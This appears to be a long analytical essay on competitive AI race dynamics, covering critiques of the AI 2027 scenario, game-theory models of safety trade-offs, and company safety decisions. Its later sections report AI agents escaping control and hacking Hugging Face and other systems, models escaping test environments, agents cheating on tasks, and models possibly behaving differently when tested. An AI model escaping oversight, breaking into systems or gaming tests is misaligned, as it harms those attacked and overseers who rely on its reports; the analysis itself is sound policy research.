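Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's claims, dismissed AI 2027 in 2025 as a work of fiction rather than science. This is true in the sense that OpenBrain does not exist and nobody has observed an Agent-4. Vivid details, such as a 6–4 committee vote, can also make a chain of guesses feel like a report of real events.

This criticism is most damaging to AI 2027's predictions about society. Narayanan and Kapoor found Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast eerily accurate about technology but largely wrong about its social effects, and they say he conceded this in a discussion with one of them. The crucial steps in AI 2027, from the committee's vote to the handover of the armed forces, depend on how people and institutions behave, so his good record of predicting what AI can do lends those steps little support.

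But the causes in a fictional scenario can still be real. Governments write imaginary wars to find weaknesses in their plans. A critic still has to say which step in the scenario would fail and why, as Buterin did with the plague and Narayanan and Kapoor did with the move from capability to power. Marcus signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so he evidently did not think that weak forecasts made AI safe.

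The AI 2027 team answers that it published research on timing and the speed of AI progress alongside the story, and that people have to act on their best guess when proof may come too late. It makes the same argument against Narayanan and Kapoor, who call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because its true probability could be zero. Their essay compares it to asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the matter. The essay contrasts this with nuclear war, whose probability depends on events that nobody can measure in advance.

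The AI Futures Project doubts that the line is so clear. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. In early 2020, it adds, some people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. These examples show that a risk can deserve preparation before anyone can measure it, though they don't show that AI is likely to take over. The asteroid supports the same point, since a 2% chance was reason enough to keep watching it.

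### What would favour each side

| Question | Evidence that people would keep control | Evidence for AI 2027's path |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs AI research? | People still choose the questions and judge the results after AI does nearly all the tasks | A developer lets AI design and train its successor, and staff cannot follow how |
| When does AI get more access? | Companies and armed forces widen it only after tests, even when a rival moves first | They widen it early because a rival has |
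| How persuasive is AI? | Trained people with simple tools remain about as good at getting others to act against their interests | AI becomes clearly better at it |
| Do AIs police one another? | Models set to watch other models reliably report misconduct | They hide it or join in |
| Does defence keep pace? | Detection and air filtering spread before AI makes new pathogens easy to design | The ability to design them arrives first |

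The evidence so far on the automation of AI research is mixed. In a paper for the research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research. But no system that a developer has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That fits Narayanan's expectation that people will remain essential, but it also fits an early stage of the AI 2027 scenario, in which people direct the research until mid-2027.

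Outsiders could easily miss the change. Sarma and colleagues note that developers do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power their AI researchers use, or how much AI-generated ideas have contributed to improvements in new models. Narayanan thinks a closed research loop would be a better target for regulation than how much computing power a developer uses. A regulator could enforce such a rule only if companies had to disclose which parts of their research people still do.

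## Why competitors might cut safety: the game theory

A company may decide whether to keep people in charge of its AI research based on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when such expectations would lead developers to take risks they would refuse if they had no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied game theory to AI in a short model that researchers still build on.

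### A leader with a rival close behind

In a simple model of the race, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

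A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake only by going just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking does not pay as long as

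s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so in the paper's result it chooses s = min(1, Δ/e). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team could do better by changing only its own choice.

With a gap of 0.2, an enmity of 0.2 allows complete safety. An enmity of 0.5 reduces the leader's safety to 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster, and an enmity of 1 reduces it to 0.2, which means an 80% chance. The trailing team loses in all three cases, but in the last two the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

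Capability and safety are measured in the same unit here, so a capability gap of 0.2 would offset the slowdown from a fifth of complete safety. At an enmity of 1, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead offsets. At 0.5, it can take twice as many.

Both teams may be worse off as a result. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader expects a payoff of 0.4 and the trailing team expects 0.2. If the trailing team could bind itself not to overtake, the leader would choose complete safety, and the leader would get 1 and the trailing team 0.5. An unenforced promise would not work, because the trailing team could get about 0.8 by overtaking a completely safe leader.

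### More teams, and more knowledge

The paper also calculates how risky a race is before anyone knows the gap, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it safe. A team gains little by skimping on safety when µ is high, because capability mostly decides the race. When µ is close to zero, skimping decides who wins, and the teams take no precautions.

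The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster at an enmity of 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. With µ at 2, the average gap between them is 0.67 in a race of two and 0.33 in a race of five. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

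More surprisingly, knowing the teams' capabilities can increase the danger. Take two teams with µ at 2, neither of which knows its own capability or the other's. If one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 10% chance of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams keep their safety at 1.

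If the teams learn the gap and it is 1 or more, the leader remains completely safe, as before. If it is smaller, which happens three-quarters of the time, a modest cut in safety by the other team could decide the race, so the leader has to cut safety too. When teams would have taken some risk without knowing the gap, learning that it is large reduces the danger, but in this model learning that the race is close increases it by more. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". More information isn't always worse, even in their model. With two teams and both enmity and µ at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

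Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more on speed. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

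### When racing endangers the racer

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between countries this way. A country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so pausing while the rival continues makes it less secure. The formula leaves out the harm a misaligned AI would do to the country that built it. The paper justifies this by calling defeat by a rival an immediate danger and misalignment a future one, but the omission largely determines the result.

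*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. The paper adds that a race could provoke a rival to attack before the project was finished, and that success could give the project's leaders enough power to end democracy at home. If these dangers are serious, a country would rather hold back as long as its rival does too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

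In the paper's illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table prints the 2 and the 0 in the opposite order, but its argument requires this reading.) If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better if q is above 1/9, so a country would need only about 11% confidence in its rival. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, the country would need 50% confidence.

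*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be before a country does better by not building superintelligence when its rival has stopped. Let W be the gain from winning safely, D the loss from a catastrophe, and p the chance that whoever builds superintelligence causes one. If nobody builds it, everyone gets zero. A country that builds it alone gets (1 − p)W − pD on average, which is negative when p is above W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

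The people deciding may weigh these outcomes differently from everyone else. A commenter on the post pointed out that superintelligence built soon might save an ageing leader from death, which would make winning worth far more to that leader and raise the threshold.

In the post's model, a country should still race if its rival is racing, because staying out would not make the rival's AI any safer. That can change if racing makes AI more dangerous. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, a catastrophe is worth −9, and a developer working alone has a 20% chance of causing one. A country that stays out has an expected payoff of −0.8 − (0.2 × 9), or −2.6. If it joins on equal terms, its chances of winning and losing cancel out, so its expected payoff is −9 times the chance of catastrophe. Once competition raises that chance above about 29%, the country does better to stay out even if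 its rival continues. The effect that Armstrong and colleagues describe could therefore be a reason to leave a race as well as to cut safety in one.

### Safer technology, riskier choices

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that making AI safer might not always reduce the danger. The paper models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better. Any disaster harms both states.

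In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if the chance of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing state waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. Research that cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely overall, since the states would start using it. Once they use it at every stage, further improvements reduce the danger. Similarly, an AI developer might deploy a suspect model because a monitoring method made it seem just safe enough.

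In the model, a state that is behind but still has a chance gains the most by cutting safety. A state far behind may give up, and one that has drawn level can wait for a safer version, so the closest race is not always the most dangerous. If enmity is high and the trailing state's older technology works fairly well, the danger falls when that state catches up. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that anyone should help a rival catch up, because reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never makes the race safer.

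### When players can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses a safety level once and cannot react to the others. Real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while knowledge of safety advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster becomes possible, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

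Suppose each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances half as fast as a firm at full speed. When both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If one slows down while the other races, it gives up 0.5 × 2, or 1. The outcome depends on how these gains compare with the rate at which disasters occur:

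- Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing, so they race.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but endless racing by both firms is not.

The firms in the model care only about their own lost profits, so a risk that counts as low for them may be intolerable for everyone else. With a constant disaster rate of 0.4, they would race forever, and a disaster would be certain to happen eventually.

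Knowing a rival's progress helps sustain pacing in this model. If firms can hide new AI models until release, one of them can race in secret and build up a lead before the other responds. The curse of too much information arises in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams that learn how close the race is can respond only by cutting safety. Here, firms learn whether a rival has kept to the slower pace, and can punish it by racing if it has not.

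Transparency can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which firms decide when to stop for good, and each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. With too little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster news of a rival's decision makes it safer to stop first, but also more tempting to wait until the rival has stopped. In one example with little trust, cutting the average delay in the news below about 2.3 units of time removes the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6.

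### How well the assumptions fit AI

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more safety always means slower development. That is true of a delay for testing, but not of alignment work that saves as much time as it takes. The model's safety variable, s, should therefore cover only precautions that slow a developer down. Competition could increase safety work that doesn't.

Speed can also reduce safety even when a developer spends the same share of its resources on safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more capable one replaces it. Giving the AI more computing power for that work might make up some of the difference. Many game-theory models leave out this option. For example, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists as a limitation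 that its model assumes safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, however much the players invest in it.

The assumption that a disaster harms everyone fits an AI takeover better than ordinary accidents. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race over many rounds, only the player who ignored safety suffers the setback. Each player then has its own reason to be careful, but a careful player no longer has to fear a rival's accident. Stafford and colleagues modeled both shared and individual risk, and their main results held for both.

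Experiments with people have mostly tested risks that fall only on the person taking them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players choose each round between safe development, which gains 1 point of progress, and unsafe development, which gains 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and every unsafe choice adds to a player's chance of losing all their winnings, including any prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, which fits Stafford and colleagues' account of the frustrated laggard. Players also responded to their opponent's previous choice. These findings are weaker evidence about executives or governments, who would be risking other people's lives as well as their own position.

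Another simplification is that the team with the highest score always wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) replaces this rule with a probability of winning that depends on each side's capability and on how uncertain the technology is. The more uncertain the technology, the less sure a country can be that sacrificing safety will bring victory.

The least realistic assumption may be that everyone knows the risk. Developers and their critics give estimates from close to zero to over 90%, and people with different estimates are in effect playing different games. Suppose the race becomes a trust dilemma when the risk exceeds 10%. A developer that puts the risk at 2% will race whatever its rival does. A rival that puts it at 20% would stop if the first developer did, but sees that it won't, and so may race too. Among several companies, the most optimistic one can push the others to race,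 and it is also the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

### Telling the games apart

A company might race because it always prefers to, or because it expects its rivals to race. Observers can't tell which until a rival slows down.

| Game | If the rival stops | If the rival races | What observers would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Support for a joint halt, but secret development when cheating is hard to detect |
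| Trust dilemma | Stop | Race | A slowdown soon after reliable evidence that the rival has slowed |
| Deadlock (both players prefer racing to a joint halt) | Race | Race | Refusal of a joint halt even if it could be reliably enforced |
| Harmony (each player prefers to stop whatever the rival does) | Stop | Stop | A halt while rivals continue |

Public statements are weak evidence of whether companies would slow down if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take these answers to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could give the same answers, since it would also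 prefer a joint halt to a race. Stronger evidence would be companies accepting inspections that exposed valuable secrets, or slowing down after a rival had verifiably done so.

New evidence of danger would also help show which game developers are playing. If a serious warning makes a developer more willing to stop alongside its rivals, it was probably racing because it thought the risk was lower. If it accepts that the danger is greater and still refuses a reliable joint halt, it must value winning very highly or care little about the harm to others.

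Armstrong and colleagues' model and supporters of leading carefully both predict that a developer will take more precautions when its lead is longer. But only the precautions that slow it down should change much. If a developer is just as hasty with a large lead as with a small one, competition is probably not the main cause of its haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience for the benefits, disregard for the risk to others and the desire to win the contest. The first two could affect even a company with no rivals.

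## What AI companies have done about safety while competing

If the game theory is right, competition should mainly erode the precautions that slow a developer down, such as long tests and pauses. Since 2023, leading companies appear to have weakened such precautions under competitive pressure several times, but they have also accepted some delays that nobody forced on them. Outsiders learn of these decisions mostly from company announcements, unnamed employees and lawsuits. Companies like to publicise their caution, while journalists and litigants look for haste, so neither set of examples is a fair sample.

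### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week with later models. One current tester called this "reckless" (quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

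The eight people's accounts are good evidence that testing time fell, but weaker evidence of why. GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessor, and later models may have needed less testing if they differed little from those already on sale. OpenAI had also begun to automate its tests, which can reduce weeks of staff work to hours. Automation would not explain the complaint about resources, though. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the company's newly revised safety policy.

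The timing is consistent with competition as the cause. OpenAI had few close rivals when it tested GPT-4, and by 2025 it was competing with Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. But this compares only one company at two dates, and its products, staff and methods had also changed in between. Days of testing are also a crude measure. A more useful one would be the number of serious faults users found after release that a longer test would have caught.

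### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's revised policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers the most severe risks from its models. Under it, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

The April 2025 revision allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, in the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation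 and disinformation as a critical risk.

OpenAI wrote the exception itself, so there is little doubt that it considers its rivals' conduct when it sets its standards. The exception allows OpenAI to lower those standards, but that does not mean it has done so. The company has promised to acknowledge publicly when it uses the exception, so outsiders should be able to tell.

The check on overall risk protects people less than it seems to. If one company already sells a model that helps users make a biological weapon, a second such model adds little danger, because anyone who wants the help can already get it. But with loss of control, each developer whose model might escape adds a separate chance of disaster, no matter how many other companies are taking the same risk.

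### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied stricter safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of stronger models if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

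Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those meant to stop people with modest expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, but it weakened its commitments about future models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation Anthropic makes for the whole industry.

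Anthropic says that competition was the main reason it withdrew the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Yet the policy concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up.

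Anthropic also gave technical reasons in its post announcing the change. It said the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic added that the strictest level of security might be impossible for any company to reach without government help.

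A developer without rivals would have faced the same difficulties, but it could have waited for the trial to finish or for better security. When companies compete, one that waits risks falling behind, so a technical problem becomes a reason to give up the promise.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. A later version broadened this to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely. They also thought the old policy created a perverse incentive, because a company that must pause when it crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it. They would rather a company say honestly what it will do than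 make a promise it would break. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

Earlier revisions attracted less attention. In May 2025 Anthropic applied a stricter set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, to a model for the first time. That same month it narrowed the standard's security requirements to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. It said the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks in question. In 2024 it had disclosed that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic loosened each requirement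 at about the time it became inconvenient.

### What Anthropic still promises

The new policy's appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic would delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams in fields that matter to international security.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
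| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise to delay while ahead resembles the leader's choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Critics can also check whether it is kept, since supporters of leading carefully predict this behaviour. But none of the promises requires a delay when a less careful competitor is close behind. OpenBrain faces that situation in *AI 2027* when its committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has the appendix.

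Anthropic partly made up for the lost pause by promising to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In May, METR found that a section of the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Much of the evidence came from a small internal survey about use of the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. The section also failed to account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

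METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. The episode exposed poor reasoning about a model that was probably safe. The cause could have been haste or inexperience with a new kind of document. Anthropic had also given METR unpublished material to help with the review, which a company mainly interested in hiding weak work would be unlikely to do. Such reasoning would matter much more with a dangerous model, because Anthropic now relies on these reports to justify carrying on.

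### A resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned on 8 September, two months before he would have received shares in Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

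Giving up the shares suggests that Coxon was sincere, though he could still be wrong. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared asking him about extinction to asking an air-conditioning repairman about climate change. Coxon's statement condemned the companies' general course and did not name a test or safeguard that either company had dropped. Someone in his job would see how fast the work was moving but perhaps not how managers decided about safety. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures there were "very siloed", so even staff could not tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it.

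That objection does not apply to Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reply that Coxon was correct. Coxon blamed competition. In an interview described in Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*, he said that people at these companies are serious when they ask for regulation because they find themselves "trapped in a race". Anthropic answered that it tests its models aggressively and builds in some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

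Employees who resign and employees who stay are both biased samples of staff opinion. The most worried people are the most likely to leave, and many of those who stay own shares that will be worth more if the company grows quickly. An annual anonymous survey of all technical staff would be a better measure of opinion than either group.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days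 later, from Hugging Face.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The state is trying to win a case, so its account of OpenAI's culture needs more support than its account of the incidents, which rests partly on the company's own admissions. Some of the conduct also has an innocent explanation, because testers often have to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. This does not excuse a weak testing environment or poor monitoring, but a company can make such mistakes even if it has no rivals.

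OpenAI's spokesperson said the California attorney general's suit singled the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is partly true. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had gone online without permission and hacked another company, according to an Associated Press story carried by SHOOTonline. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, after staff had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet.

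If several leading companies made similar mistakes, OpenAI's culture cannot be the whole cause. The companies might all have been hurrying because of one another, or they might have built agents capable of escaping before anyone knew how to contain them, which could have happened even without competition. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since promised more isolated testing environments and significantly more spending on ways to intervene when agents misbehave. OpenAI could presumably have afforded at least some of this earlier.

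### Precautions that companies took anyway

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Those organisations used it to find and repair flaws in their software. Business Today reported that the model could also escape its testing environment. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The public therefore waited about two months for a model of this class that Anthropic could have sold in April.

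Anthropic's competitive position may have made restricting the release of Mythos easier than it looks. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic was in little danger of losing customers to an equally good rival. It also had reason to fear lawsuits and a damaged reputation if criminals used the model to break into banks. Restricting release does not prevent a company from using a model in its own research, where *AI 2027* predicts the greatest danger will arise.

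Anthropic came closer to slowing research when it postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, which Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay would last at least six weeks and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei said the company's precautions have caused "costly delays", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

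Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so the delay could set Anthropic back. How much it loses depends on what it does in the meantime, since researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait to begin training. Anthropic also benefits from part of the work. It has been fixing security flaws and building restricted computing clusters, which make its models and trade secrets harder to steal. Outsiders know about the original schedule only from Anthropic.

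Other examples are smaller. OpenAI has said it paused parts of the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic aimed to have, by January 2027, an internal method that could match all the participants in its public reward programme combined at finding ways round its safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met that target in October with an automated system. Competing companies may be more likely to keep up safety work that AI can speed up in this way than work that requires them to wait.

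### Large differences between competitors

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
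| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and three of the most capable models were among those that cheated least. If competition forced every developer down to the lowest standard, these rates should be similar. Companies evidently can do better than their least careful rival without falling behind.

The comparison is less informative about which companies care most about safety. Google's two models are at opposite ends of a wide range of cheating rates, so a developer's attitude cannot explain all the variation. xAI's high rate fits the theory that developers who are behind cut more corners, but one model is too few to test it. California is suing the company with the lowest rate, which suggests that a company's models can rarely cheat in tests even if it does not control its experimental agents well. A model may also cheat less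 when it detects that it is being tested.

The market rewards the part of safety that customers can observe, which gives AI companies a commercial reason to keep cheating rates low. A business that pays an agent to repair its software does not want one that rigs the tests so that its repair seems to work. Customers will sooner or later notice this kind of failure, so they can punish it. They have much less power over a model that does everything they ask of it well but would act differently if it gained control of something important. Most customers also don't see what happens inside the company before release.

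### What the state laws change

Until 2026, an American developer that broke its own safety policy risked mainly damage to its reputation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each.

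New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It shortens the deadline for reporting a critical incident to 72 hours and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no other state required when Illinois passed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

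The fines are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, and the leading developers earn far more than that. The penalties could be even smaller in California's suit against OpenAI, which was brought under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. Either could cost OpenAI much more than the fines.

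The new laws will probably work mainly by making neglect harder to hide. Customers, insurers and litigants can act on an incident report, and an auditor might catch a weak argument before the company relies on it.

A company that writes its own safety rules, chooses the tests and judges the results has a lot of freedom even when the rules are legally binding. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models able to work independently over long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. It also said it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on indirect tests, Fortune (2026) reported.

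Such a law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is hard to violate. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published separate documents to meet their legal obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves practices that go beyond the law to the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. Regulators may find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in a voluntary document.

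### What the record can show

Nobody can observe how OpenAI or Anthropic would have behaved without rivals. The clearest evidence of competition's effect comes from their written commitments, in which both say that their precautions depend partly on what competitors do. Their conduct is harder to interpret. Competitive pressure could explain shorter tests, a poorly supported risk report and escaped agents, but so could automation, inexperience and technical difficulty.

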